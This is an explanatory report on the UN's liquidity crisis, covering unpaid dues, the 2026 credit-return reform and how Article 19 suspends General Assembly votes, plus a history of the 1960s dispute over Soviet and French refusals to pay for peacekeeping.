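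Paying late is normal at the UN, and most of the states that do it owe too little for the delay to matter. Only 55 of the 193 members paid their 2026 dues within the 30 days allowed. By the end of April 106 had paid in full, which Pollard called a 20-year high for the time of year, and by early July 119 had, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). In 2025, 145 had paid by the start of December, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

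China usually pays its regular-budget bill in full by the end of the year, so it hardly appears in the arrears figures, but the UN has to do without much of that money for most of the year. At the end of April 2026, China still owed $429 million of its $635 million bill for the year, enough to run the regular budget for six weeks. It had paid in full by October.

The United States is the main non-payer, and it withholds deliberately. In April it owed $2.04 billion of the $2.8 billion outstanding, or 73 per cent. Adhana put one unnamed state's share at over 90 per cent in October. The US share grows over the year because late payers clear their bills. A small group of states cannot pay. Russia's delegate told the Fifth Committee that sanctions can block bank transfers. These cases need different treatment, but they did not cause the crisis. Apart from the United States, China and Japan, members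 together owed the regular budget only about $180 million in April.

The debts to the other accounts are nearly as concentrated. UN Press gives the largest debtors on 30 April 2026:

| Account | Total unpaid | Largest debtors |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $2.8 billion | United States $2.04 billion, China $429 million, Japan $152 million |
| Peacekeeping | $3.5 billion | United States $2.25 billion, China $870 million, Venezuela $94 million |
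| Tribunals | $91 million | United States $44 million, Russia $29 million, China $9 million |

These totals come to about $6.4 billion. The European Union's delegate put the total at $6.5 billion, nearly 76 per cent of a year's assessments. By October, unpaid peacekeeping dues had reached $4.1 billion, according to *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026). Some of that rise is seasonal, because the peacekeeping year starts in July and brings new bills. Still, peacekeeping and the regular budget were together short by more than $5.5 billion in the autumn, and the United States owed about three quarters of it.

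### Credits for money the UN never collected

Until mid-2026, the UN's rule on returning unspent money as credits made the shortage worse. The rule reasonably ensured that no member paid more than its share of what the UN actually spent. But as Camelli points out in *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works*, the UN applied it as if members had paid for the whole budget. It compared its spending with the budget, without accounting for how much cash it had collected.

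Suppose an organisation has a budget of $100 million. One member owes $25 million and pays nothing, and the others pay their $75 million in full. The organisation spends the $75 million and has no cash left. It is also $25 million under budget, so it owes its members $25 million in credits.

The next year's budget is again $100 million, but after the credits the organisation can bill only $75 million. The paying members owe three quarters of that, or $56.25 million, which is all the organisation has to spend if the same member again pays nothing. It ends the year $43.75 million under budget, and after that amount is credited, the paying members owe only $42.2 million in the third year. Income falls by a quarter each year, although the budget has not changed and most members have paid every bill. The non-payer gets credits too, so its bill falls from $25 million to $18.75 million in the second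 year even though it has paid nothing.

The real cycle had the same mechanism but was slower. The UN deducts credits from a regular-budget bill two years later, and even the United States usually pays something. The UN's Board of Auditors called the cycle a "potentially dangerous spiral", and Secretary-General António Guterres called it a race to bankruptcy. In autumn 2025 he asked the Assembly to suspend the return of credits against the 2026 bill, according to IISD. In January 2026 he wrote to members warning of "imminent financial collapse".

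The largest credits were still to come. Under the old rule, the UN would have had to take $225 million off peacekeeping bills in July 2026, $420 million off regular-budget bills in January 2027 and another $900 million off peacekeeping bills in July 2027. UN Controller Chandramouli Ramanathan gave these figures in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). UN officials gave two different totals because the often quoted $1.3 billion covers only 2027, while $1.5 billion also includes July 2026.

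### What the Assembly changed on 30 June 2026

The Fifth Committee agreed by consensus on 30 June, after several nights of talks, to change when the UN has to return credits to members, and the Assembly adopted the new rule the same day. The UN still calculates credits the same way, and every member remains entitled to its full share.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN immediately returns money from three sources: cancelled commitments from earlier periods, income above the forecast, and dues for the year that it collected but did not spend. It defers any credit that exists only because members did not pay, records it in memorandum accounts, and returns it once the missing dues arrive.

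In the example above, the organisation collected $75 million and spent all of it, so under the new rule it returns nothing. It bills the full $100 million in the second year and collects $75 million again.

| Year | Cash collected under the old rule | Cash collected under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 million | $75 million |
| 2 | $56.25 million | $75 million |
| 3 | $42.2 million | $75 million |

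If the organisation had spent only $70 million of its $75 million, it would return the other $5 million. The paying members would get their part as a reduction in their next bill, and the non-payer's part, $1.25 million, would reduce its arrears. If the non-payer later paid the missing $25 million on top of its current dues, the organisation would return that money to all members according to their shares. If sanctions or similar obstacles prevented a state from paying, its credits count towards the payment it could not make.

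The new rule puts more of the cost of non-payment on members that pay. Under the old rule, the paying members in the example paid $75 million and got $18.75 million back, so they covered three quarters of what the organisation spent. Now they cover all of it, and they recover the $18.75 million only if the non-payer settles its debt. The European Union's delegate had warned in May that the burden could not keep falling on members that meet their obligations. The EU still welcomed the agreement, presumably because the organisation could not have paid its staff without it.

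Late payment remains a problem under the new rule. If a large contributor pays in late October and the UN cannot spend all the money by the end of December, it has to give back the rest because that part is backed by cash. The UK delegate had cautioned that a badly designed change could have unintended effects on when members pay, and it is too early to know whether this change will.

Ramanathan now expected to return about $320 million over the following 12 months instead of $1.5 billion, according to UN Press' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. That gave the UN more than $1.2 billion in extra cash. But the UN benefits only as each credit would have fallen due, and none of the regular-budget saving arrives before January 2027. The day after the vote, Ramanathan told reporters that the UN had collected 56 per cent of the year's regular-budget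 dues and would run out of cash after August unless more came in. He compared the organisation to a boat that could now reach the coast for repairs but was too weak to keep sailing.

The change is a four-year trial, starting with the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. Xinhua reported a start date of July 2027, but the resolution specifies 2026, and the $225 million that Ramanathan expected to save in July 2026 depends on that date. At its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, the Assembly will review the results and decide whether to continue the trial. If it does not extend the trial, the old rule returns around 2030.

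### Peacekeeping and staff cuts

In October 2025 Guterres told peacekeeping missions to cut their spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. The UN attributed the cuts to announced reductions in members' payments, and the missions' mandates had not shrunk. Singapore's delegate, speaking for the South-East Asian states, said in May 2026 that the restrictions had "drastically affected" the missions' ability to operate safely and effectively.

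Together with those cuts, the credits due in 2026 and 2027 would have left some missions with 60 to 65 per cent of their original budgets, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026). Ramanathan said that peacekeeping "would have nearly collapsed".

At headquarters, the shortage threatened even the annual meeting of world leaders in September 2026. The meeting went ahead, after Ramanathan said in July that he would make it happen by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

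The UN also abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, by Navarro's count. Ellmers, in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*, puts the planned reduction at about 2,600, and the US mission to the UN uses nearly the same number. The UN can lift a hiring freeze when the money arrives, but these posts have been removed from the budget. Unpaid dues don't account for all of the cuts. Guterres presented them as part of a wider reform programme, UN80, and the United States wanted a smaller organisation anyway.

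A smaller budget lowers every member's bill but doesn't make members more likely to pay. If a state with a 22 per cent share pays nothing, the UN is short of 22 per cent of its dues whether the budget is $3.8 billion or $3.4 billion. The cuts reduce the gap in dollars and make the reserves last slightly longer. But when Guterres presented his 2027 budget in October 2026, with more relocations and post cuts, a UN News report carried by Global Issues acknowledged that efficiency gains would not be enough to end the cash crisis.

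## How a country loses its General Assembly vote

The UN's only sanction against members that do not pay is the loss of their vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for "the preceding two full years". The Assembly can still let a member vote if it could not pay because of "conditions beyond the control of the Member".

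### Which debts count, and from when

The Charter contains no method for this calculation, so the UN developed its own. The United Nations' *Article 19*, a legal study of how the Assembly applied that article in the later 1990s, describes the method. The Secretary-General still used it in his letters of 2025.

Arrears on every assessed account, including peacekeeping, count towards the loss of a vote. In January 2026 Venezuela owed the regular budget only about $38 million, according to The National (2026). But Guterres (2025), in *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General*, wrote that Venezuela had to pay $115.7 million to recover its vote, because most of its debt is for peacekeeping. Unpaid voluntary pledges and unpaid dues to the specialised agencies do not count.

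Unpaid bills become arrears only on the following 1 January, so a state's arrears can rise only on that date and can only shrink during the rest of the year. The UN reads "two full years" as calendar years. Throughout 2025 it compared each state's arrears with its bills for 2023 and 2024, and in January 2026 it switched to those for 2024 and 2025.

The UN counts arrears after credits but compares them with bills before credits, which slightly favours the debtor. In 2025 the staff levy credit alone lowered regular-budget bills by nearly 9 per cent. At that rate, a typical member with no earlier debts could pay nothing for two years, owe about 91 per cent of the threshold and keep its vote for another year.

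Under the UN Charter, whether a state loses its vote depends only on the size of its debt. A state with dues of 100 a year that pays 30 every year owes 210 after three years and loses its vote, although it has paid something each year. Some news reports wrongly describe the test as two years without any payment. *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, attributes this version to Sharon Birch, the spokesperson for the Assembly's president. In the same article, Birch correctly says that the UN puts partial payments towards a state's oldest debts and that these payments can be enough to save its vote.

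### An automatic penalty

Suspension does not require a decision. When reporters asked in January 2026 what happens to a member that does not pay, UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said it was "not a decision of the Secretary-General" (China Daily, 2026).

The Secretary-General calculates which states are over the arrears threshold and lists them in a letter to the President of the Assembly, along with the minimum payment each would need to make to get back under it. He sends a letter at the start of each session, when the session resumes, and for special and emergency sessions, so there can be several in a year. The President draws the Assembly's attention to each letter, and an addendum follows when a listed state pays enough.

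The Assembly has to act only if it wants to allow a state that has not paid to vote. But the penalty works only if members are willing to hold votes. In 1964–65 the Assembly avoided voting rather than apply the rule to the Soviet Union.

A suspended state remains a member, keeps its seat and can still speak. In October 2025, while Afghanistan's vote was suspended, its representative told the Assembly that the refusal to exempt it was "deeply concerning and disheartening", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. Afghanistan could not vote when the Assembly elected 14 members of the Human Rights Council the same day.

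Article 19 applies only to the General Assembly. A state that has lost its Assembly vote would keep its vote on the Security Council if it had a seat there, and a permanent member would keep its veto.

### How large a debt can grow

Suppose a state's dues are 100 a year, it starts with no debt, and it wants to pay as little as it can without losing its vote. Leaving aside the difference between net and gross, it can do this:

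| Year | Paid during the year | Arrears next 1 January | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Kept |
| 2 | 1 | 199 | 200 | Kept |
| 3 | 100 | 199 | 200 | Kept |
| 4 | 100 | 199 | 200 | Kept |

In the first two years the state pays 1 instead of 200. After that it has to pay 100 a year, the same as a member that pays on time, but it never has to pay back the 199 it still owes. In effect it pays every bill two years late. If it stops paying again, it loses its vote the next January and can get it back at any time by paying 100.

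Article 19 therefore limits a state's debt but does not make the state pay it off. The limit is also higher than the table suggests. Each January the UN sends a new bill, which does not count as arrears for another year, so the state can vote while owing almost 300. And if the gap between gross and net bills is as large as it was in the 2025 regular budget, the limit on arrears is about 219 instead of 200.

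Some countries' payment records look much like this. *UN liquidity crisis*, an analysis by the human rights organisation ISHR, lists nine states that had unpaid regular-budget dues at the end of every year in its data, which goes back to 2019. Only two, Afghanistan and Sao Tome and Principe, were over the threshold in January 2025. The other seven, including Argentina, Pakistan and the United States, still had their votes. Some of these governments are probably slow or short of money rather than calculating, and ISHR notes that most late payers settle most of what they owe the following year. But Article 19 gives them little reason to pay on time.

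Falling budgets lower the threshold. If the state's dues drop from 100 to 90 a year, the threshold falls to 190 the next January and 180 the January after. To stay under it, the state has to pay 100 in each of those two years, although the UN bills it only 90. This repays 20 of its old debt, and it can carry the remaining 179 indefinitely. The UN cut its 2026 regular budget by 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent drop in this example. When budgets grow, a state at the limit can let its debt grow with them.

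A cut in a state's share of the budget has the same effect, which is hard on countries whose economies have collapsed. Venezuela's rate fell by more than half in 2025. It still owes the old bills at the old rates, but from January 2027 the UN will compare that debt with two years of smaller bills. The lower rate also explains much of ISHR's figure that Venezuela owes nearly 16 years of contributions, because ISHR divides the old debt by the new, smaller bill. Venezuela paid enough to recover its vote in 2017, so the figure does not mean it has gone 16 years without paying.

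The Committee on Contributions considered ways to tighten the rule in 1998 and 1999, according to the United Nations study. One was to compare net arrears with net bills, which would lower the regular-budget part of the threshold by about 9 per cent on the 2025 figures. Others were to do the calculation twice a year or to start the "full year" on 1 July. The UN's legal office advised that an Assembly resolution would be enough to change the practice. The Committee put off a decision and recommended that no change take effect before 2001. Guterres was still using gross bills and whole calendar years in 2025.

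None of these changes would have removed the incentive to stay in arrears. A state at the limit would have to make one extra payment to get under a lower limit, but could then carry the smaller debt for just as long.

### Exemptions and payment plans

A state that cannot pay may ask to keep its vote. It has to write to the President of the Assembly at least two weeks before the Committee on Contributions meets in June. The Committee asks for evidence such as figures on national income, government revenue, foreign exchange and debt, and then advises the Assembly, which usually decides in October. The exemption normally lasts until the session ends the following September, and it does not reduce what the state owes the UN.

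A state can lose its vote on 1 January, but the Committee does not meet until June. In the 1990s the Committee considered three ways to close this gap and adopted none of them: automatic interim exemptions, a later date for the calculation, and special sessions. It thought automatic exemptions would weaken Article 19 and prejudge the requests. A later date would mean rewriting the financial regulations, and special sessions would cost money.

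The Committee has no fixed test for "conditions beyond the control" of a state. It doubted that one set of guidelines could suit every request, and agreed to judge each on its circumstances, using precedent where helpful. Eighteen states asked for exemptions in the later 1990s, nine of them at least twice. Most cited economic difficulties, political instability or natural disasters.

Sanctions are a harder case. Iraq argued in the mid-1990s that the Security Council's embargo had deprived it of all its financial resources. It offered to pay in its own currency or out of $300,000 in frozen funds. But UN agencies in Iraq had no need for the currency, and a Council resolution allowed the release of frozen money only for humanitarian purposes. The Committee could not agree on the request. Some members thought the statistics were inadequate, and one view was that the question was political and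 outside the Committee's mandate. Iraq then took a draft resolution to the Fifth Committee, which voted 48 to 3, with 23 abstentions, to close the debate. Iraq was still on the arrears list in 1999.

Venezuela is in a similar position now. A UN official told The National that, because of sanctions and financial constraints, the organisation does not expect to receive the money. These causes seem at least partly beyond Venezuela's control, but it has no exemption.

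The Assembly was more accommodating to Belarus and Ukraine, which argued that their peacekeeping rates dated from the Soviet period and were far beyond what they could now afford. In December 1994 the Assembly agreed to treat their peacekeeping arrears as the result of circumstances beyond their control. It later moved both countries to a group with lower rates, after Portugal and Greece volunteered to move to a group with higher rates and cover the lost income.

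South Africa got the best terms, since the Assembly cancelled its debt, which an ordinary exemption does not do. In 1995, because of the apartheid regime, the Assembly accepted South Africa's request not to pay its dues for 30 September 1974 to 23 June 1994 and spread the cost over the other members. It added that the decision should "under no circumstances constitute a precedent".

Poverty alone does not guarantee a country an exemption. In October 2025 the Assembly exempted Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe until the end of its 80th session, in September 2026. It refused Afghanistan for the second year running, although Afghanistan is much poorer than Bolivia. Afghanistan's minimum payment was also smaller, at $448,288 against Bolivia's $762,957 in Guterres's letter of September 2025. Afghanistan's representative, who does not speak for the Taliban, blamed their "failure and unwillingness"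 to address the country's crisis and said that this was beyond his country's control.

A state with a large old debt can also offer a multi-year payment plan. The Committee reviews the progress of these plans every year, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. The plans can take a long time. A state with annual dues of 100 and arrears of 500 that pays 130 a year reduces its debt by only 30 a year. It needs more than ten years to get below 200, and until then it needs an exemption each year to vote.

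For the smallest states, even that may be unrealistic. Sao Tome and Principe is assessed at the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, so its regular-budget bill for 2025 was less than $38,000. To keep its vote without an exemption that January, it would have had to pay at least $785,900, more than 20 times that bill. It received exemptions in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

### Who has lost the vote

The number of suspended states usually peaks in January and falls as they pay. In April 2017 Libya, Sudan and Venezuela had no vote, according to Fitzgerald's *Only 14 Countries Have Paid 2018 UN Dues*. UN Tribune's *Libya Still Without Vote in UN General Assembly* (2017) reported that only Libya was still suspended by August.

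In January 2020 seven states lost their votes, including Venezuela and Lebanon, according to Garowe Online's *Somalia among 7 countries lose vote in UN General Assembly over arrears*. A year later Africanews (2021) reported that ten states should lose theirs and that Iran needed to pay the most, $16.25 million. But three of the ten had exemptions, so only seven lost their votes, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Seven UN members lose right to vote over unpaid dues* (2021). By June only Iran and the Central African Republic still had no vote, Asia-Plus (2021) reported. Iran lost its vote again in January 2022, along with Venezuela, Sudan and five others, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Loses Vote at UN over Unpaid Dues*.

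| Date | Over the threshold | Exempt | Without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 8 | – | – |
| January 2020 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2021 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| June 2021 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| February 2022 | 4 | – | – |
| January 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| May 2024 | 6 | – | – |
| January 2025 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After the October 2025 exemptions | 4 | 2 | 2 |

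The totals without a breakdown come from the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 January 2019 from the Secretary-General* (2019) and his later letters of 27 February 2022 and 1 May 2024. For January 2023, Editorji lists the six states that lost the vote, including Gabon and Dominica, and the three that kept it.

Many of the states that recover their votes need to pay very little. In January 2025, Congo's minimum payment was $11,454 and Grenada's was $16,964. Six of the ten states on that month's list had left it by September. Their minimum payments totalled about $3.5 million, nearly all of it Ecuador's. The minimum payments for all ten states totalled $121.2 million, more than 95 per cent of it Venezuela's.

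Article 19 also stops limiting a state's debt once the state gives up its vote, because it imposes no further penalty as the debt grows. The larger the debt becomes, the more the state would have to pay to vote again. An older UN Tribune report, *Venezuela, Libya, Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Non-Payment of Dues*, put Venezuela's minimum payment at $5.1 million, less than a twentieth of the 2025 figure.

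Two published lists for 2026 differ, and both contain mistakes. In February 2026 Report named nine states, but it took them from the United Nations' year-old *Letter dated 17 February 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). Five of the nine had left the list by September 2025. In May 2026 ISHR named four states: Afghanistan, Bolivia, Sao Tome and Principe, and Venezuela. It described only Sao Tome and Principe as exempt, although Bolivia was exempt too.

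Most likely, four states were over the threshold in May 2026 and two of them, Afghanistan and Venezuela, had no vote. There may have been more in January. ISHR lists the same four states as the September 2025 letter, so its list may not reflect the new year's calculation. The agenda for the session's 72nd meeting also included an addendum to the Assembly's arrears letter, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* record, and such addenda normally report that a state has paid.

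### Is Article 19 rarely enforced?

Small or troubled states regularly lose their votes, so the rule is not "rarely enforced" for them. Six to nine states lost their votes in each January for which the table gives a breakdown, and at least 24 different states have lost theirs since 2017. They include countries at war, such as Yemen and Sudan, and small islands, such as Tonga and Dominica. Some lost their votes over sums small enough for a foreign ministry to find within a week.

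The description is much more accurate for large contributors. Iran and Venezuela are the largest payers among those 24 states, and each owes well under 1 per cent of the regular budget. No permanent member of the Security Council has ever lost its Assembly vote. The Soviet Union came closest, in 1964–65. The United States was at risk of losing its vote in 2027 until it paid $725 million in September 2026, plus $102 million for peacekeeping, according to RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026). It still owed $1.3 billion to the regular budget.

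## The Soviet and French refusal to pay, 1960–1965

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping in the Congo, and by January 1965 each owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly. Both kept their votes, because the Assembly got through its 1964–65 session almost without voting.

### Two forces and their cost

The dispute began with the Suez crisis. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October 1956, and British and French troops then landed near the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly created the UN Emergency Force, 6,000 soldiers from ten countries who stood between the two sides with Egypt's consent.

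Earlier observer missions had been cheap enough to fund from the regular budget. The Assembly opened a separate account for the Suez force and billed members $10 million, using the regular budget's scale. By October 1957 they had paid little more than half of it, according to *United Nations Financing* (Magnusson, 1967), a report for the US Library of Congress. The force later cost between $15 million and $25 million a year, and until 1962 members left about a third of each year's bill unpaid.

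The UN might have survived that shortfall, but the Congo operation was far bigger. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Belgian troops soon returned, the province of Katanga announced its secession, and the Congolese government asked for help. The Security Council authorised military assistance on 14 July, and by the end of the year the UN had about 20,000 soldiers there. The Assembly billed members $48.5 million for the rest of 1960, $100 million for the next ten months and $80 million for the eight months after that. Even in 1967, the UN's entire regular budget was about $118 million.

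Most members had not paid their Congo dues by the end of 1961. For 1960, 35 had paid and 64 had not, according to the UN accounts cited in *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (Winiarski, 1962). For January to October 1961, only 21 had paid and 78 had not. Across all accounts, members owed roughly $90 million in autumn 1961, according to Magnusson's figures.

The Assembly responded by authorising up to $200 million in UN bonds at 2 per cent interest, to be repaid from the regular budget over 25 years. This spread the dispute to the regular budget, because from 1963 the Soviet Union and France deducted their share of the bond repayments from their regular dues. The Soviet bloc also deducted its share of the cost of the small observer missions.

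### Why they refused

The Soviet Union argued that the Charter lets only the Security Council, where it had a veto, act to maintain peace, and that this power includes deciding who pays. It therefore considered the Suez force illegal because the Assembly had created it, and the Congo force illegal because it had gone beyond the Council's instructions. It also held that Articles 17 and 19 covered only the regular budget, so a member could not lose its vote over a peacekeeping debt, however large.

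The Soviet Union's own voting record made its refusal to pay harder to defend. It had voted to send the Suez crisis to the General Assembly, and it abstained on the creation of the UN Emergency Force rather than opposing it. Its delegate said then that the force was contrary to the Charter but that Egypt, the victim of aggression, had been driven to accept it. The Soviet Union had also voted for most of the Security Council's resolutions on the Congo.

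France objected to less than the Soviet Union did. It had paid for the Suez force, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk* notes, but it refused to pay for the Congo operation, mainly arguing that the Assembly's assessment created no binding obligation.

Many smaller states agreed that all members should share peacekeeping costs but thought the Council's members and other rich countries should pay most of them. The Assembly could address that complaint with discounts, and by the end of 1961 it was giving the poorest members up to 80 per cent off, but discounts could not satisfy governments that considered the whole bill illegal.

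### The Certain Expenses opinion

On 20 December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the spending it had authorised for the two forces counted as "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. Members must pay such expenses in shares set by the Assembly. France proposed an amendment asking the Court to rule first on whether the Assembly had decided on the spending in line with the Charter. The Assembly rejected the amendment, but the judges said they were free to consider the point anyway.

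The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) held, by nine votes to five, that the peacekeeping costs in dispute were expenses of the Organization. The majority began with the wording of Article 17, which gives the Assembly control of "the budget" without limiting it to regular or administrative costs. The same article refers to the "administrative budgets" of the specialised agencies, so the drafters knew how to narrow the term. The Assembly had also never limited the budget to administrative costs in practice, and since 1947 it had made yearly provision for unforeseen spending on peace and security.

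The majority also held that the Assembly has some responsibility for peace, because the Charter gives the Security Council only "primary" responsibility. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer a question to the Council when "action" is necessary, and the majority read "action" as coercion against a state. Neither force was engaged in such coercion, since Egypt had consented to the force on its territory and the Congo force had no authority to fight any state.

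Some governments relied instead on Article 43, under which members were to negotiate agreements with the Security Council on supplying troops. They argued that those agreements, not the Assembly, should determine who paid. The Court replied that Article 43 did not apply to these forces. Even if it had, a member could have insisted in the negotiations that the UN bear part of the cost, and the Assembly would then have had to divide that part among the members.

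The majority judged spending by its purpose. Spending outside the UN's purposes is not an expense of the Organization, but when the UN does something that appears to serve one of its purposes, the Court presumes that it has the power to do so. Even if the wrong organ made the decision, the UN might still owe the money, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

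Finally, the majority pointed out that the Assembly had treated the costs of both forces as expenses of the Organization year after year, by two-thirds majorities. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the objectors were disputing that practice. Fitzmaurice (1962), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, agreed with the result but warned that an argument from practice can assume what it is meant to prove. States sometimes pay voluntarily or under protest, so their payments do not prove that they accept a duty to pay.

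Winiarski, the Court's president, was among the five dissenters. His main objection was that the two operations rested on recommendations, and a recommendation binds only the states that accept it. He could not see at what point a non-binding recommendation created a binding obligation to pay for carrying it out.

Fitzmaurice answered this with an analogy from one of the governments at the hearing, that a citizen who does not have to help build a public building can still owe the taxes that pay for it. He added that majority voting would mean little if the outvoted states could block a decision by refusing to fund it. His view seems the better one, because Article 17 requires states to pay whether or not the underlying resolution is binding.

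*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962) came close to the Soviet government's position. Koretsky, the Soviet judge, thought that the question was mainly political and that the Court should have declined it. He also rejected the majority's reliance on Egypt's consent, arguing that soldiers sent to secure a ceasefire have to be ready to enforce it, and that under the Charter only the Security Council can decide on such a force and its funding.

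### What the opinion could not compel

The Court's opinion was advisory and did not bind any state. The judges noted that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to make the Court the Charter's final interpreter. They addressed only what counts as an expense, not how the Assembly should divide the costs or exactly what members' duty to bear them involves, and they did not discuss Article 19.

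The judges also agreed less than the nine-to-five vote suggests. Four of the nine added their own opinions or declarations, and United Nations records show that a delegate sympathetic to the Soviet position stressed this in the Fifth Committee. One of the four, Judge Spiropoulos, expressly took no position on whether the operations conformed to the Charter.

The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962. The Soviet Union replied that neither the opinion nor the Assembly's acceptance of it could bind states that disagreed. But several countries that had denied owing the money now paid, so the opinion did help with governments willing to let a court settle the matter.

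### A session without votes

The United States argued that peacekeeping debts now clearly counted towards the loss of a vote. In March 1964 its ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, said that Article 19 was not open to negotiation and that only a Soviet payment could prevent its use. He put the debts of the Soviet bloc and other countries at about $92 million, according to The Press' *Payment of Debt* (1964). Privately, US officials hoped to avoid a confrontation. A State Department telegram suggested that the Soviet Union might pay some or all of its Congo arrears "under protest", so that the question would never arise.

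The Soviet Union did not pay. When the Assembly opened on 1 December 1964, it and six other states were over the threshold for losing their vote. France and eight others joined them on 1 January 1965, bringing the total to 16. To avoid a clash, the Assembly took only decisions to which no member objected, because without a vote it did not have to rule on whether the Soviet Union could take part in one.

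The Assembly could still do a little business this way, although every member in effect had a veto. By February, it had completed an election to the Economic and Social Council and agreed on interim financial arrangements for the year (United Nations, 1965).

In February Albania demanded a roll-call vote on whether to continue without voting. Stevenson said that this vote concerned only procedure and therefore left the Soviet Union's position under Article 19 undecided. His argument is hard to reconcile with the article, which makes no exception for procedural votes, but it suited both sides. On 18 February the Assembly referred the whole subject of peacekeeping to a special committee of 33 members. The Assembly did not meet again until 1 September.

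### The settlement of August 1965

By the summer the United States had concluded that it would lose. Dean Rusk reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that the Assembly would no longer support the US position. Canada had withdrawn its backing, and Britain wanted to concede even more than Rusk did. Rusk advised against forcing a vote, because the likely result was a consensus that let the Soviet Union and France off. He preferred to let the Assembly resume normal business without a decision on Article 19 and to keep the debts on the books.

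In return, Rusk wrote, the United States would not feel bound to pay for major activities it opposed if the Assembly would not make other great powers pay for those they opposed. He thought this would make the retreat easier for Congress to accept. It would also give the United States some protection against the growing number of African and Asian members, who might outvote it.

Arthur Goldberg, who had succeeded Stevenson as ambassador, announced the new position to the special committee on 16 August. He said the Assembly was not prepared to apply Article 19 and the United States would not obstruct it, but his government reserved "the same option to make exceptions" if it saw "strong and compelling reasons". The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, spoke at the same meeting, according to the film log of the United Nations' *Special Committee on Peace-Keeping Operations 15th Meeting* (1965).

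Goldberg's reservation was looser than Rusk's plan. Rusk had written of future "major activities" and wanted to protect the regular budget. The words Magnusson quotes from Goldberg include neither limit, and this made it easier for later US governments to rely on the reservation when withholding ordinary dues.

The settlement did not clear the arrears. By 1 September Britain, Canada, the Scandinavian countries and others had paid or pledged $20 million in voluntary contributions. The Soviet Union and France had hinted that they might contribute if the United States did, but gave nothing. An expert committee counted $125.9 million in arrears at the end of September, of which $82.5 million was for the Congo and $33.7 million for Suez.

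The debts went on growing. Magnusson lists 32 states that were over the Article 19 threshold in February 1967, twice as many as in January 1965. These five owed the most:

| Member | Total arrears | Payment needed to get under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $76.4 million | $37.9 million |
| China | $19.6 million | $10.0 million |
| France | $19.6 million | $3.9 million |
| Ukraine | $10.0 million | $4.9 million |
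| Poland | $5.5 million | $2.0 million |

The government in Taiwan held China's UN seat, but the UN billed it as if it governed the mainland, so it could hardly avoid defaulting. Ukraine was part of the Soviet Union but had its own UN seat.

### Failure or restraint

On one reading, the penalty failed the first time it mattered. The rule was clear enough, and a court opinion and a large Assembly majority had upheld the debts as valid. Yet the threat of losing their votes did not make either great power pay, and the Assembly then declined to carry it out. Cost cannot explain the French refusal, since France could have brought its arrears below the threshold in 1967 for less than $4 million.

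Others see the outcome as sensible restraint. The Congo operation had ended in June 1964, so the Assembly would have been suspending the votes of two permanent members of the Security Council over old bills. The Soviet Union might have walked out, and it would then have had even less reason to pay for anything else. The Assembly returned to normal business in autumn 1965, and in 1973 it again billed all members for a new force in the Middle East.

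The first reading is the better account of the penalty. Whether the Assembly was wise to hold back depends on what the Soviet Union would have done otherwise, which nobody can now test. Rusk's memorandum discusses lost votes, Congress and American freedom of action but does not mention a Soviet walkout, so it does not support the idea that the United States gave way to save the UN. Canada and Britain may have had other motives.

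The refusals had already changed how the UN paid for new missions. The Netherlands and Indonesia split the cost of the UN administration in West New Guinea, while Egypt and Saudi Arabia paid for the observers in Yemen. The Cyprus force, which began in 1964, relied on money from Cyprus, the countries that sent troops, and voluntary contributors. Members had endorsed collective responsibility for peacekeeping, but for several years they avoided applying it to new missions.

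### Can a state lawfully withhold?

The United States had withheld money on principle before the Soviet Union did. In the early 1950s the UN dismissed some American employees, at Washington's urging, over suspected Communist ties, and a UN tribunal awarded them compensation. The International Court found that the Assembly had to honour such awards. In 1954 Congress nevertheless barred the use of American contributions to pay the awards, so the UN paid them from the fund that holds its levy on staff pay.

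The opinions in Certain Expenses contain two competing accounts of when a state may refuse to pay. Fitzmaurice rejected both extremes. He argued that if the Assembly's decision to bill members were always conclusive, it could do almost anything by voting to spend money on it. But if states could withhold payment whenever they thought spending improper, the largest contributors would have a veto that the Charter never gave them.

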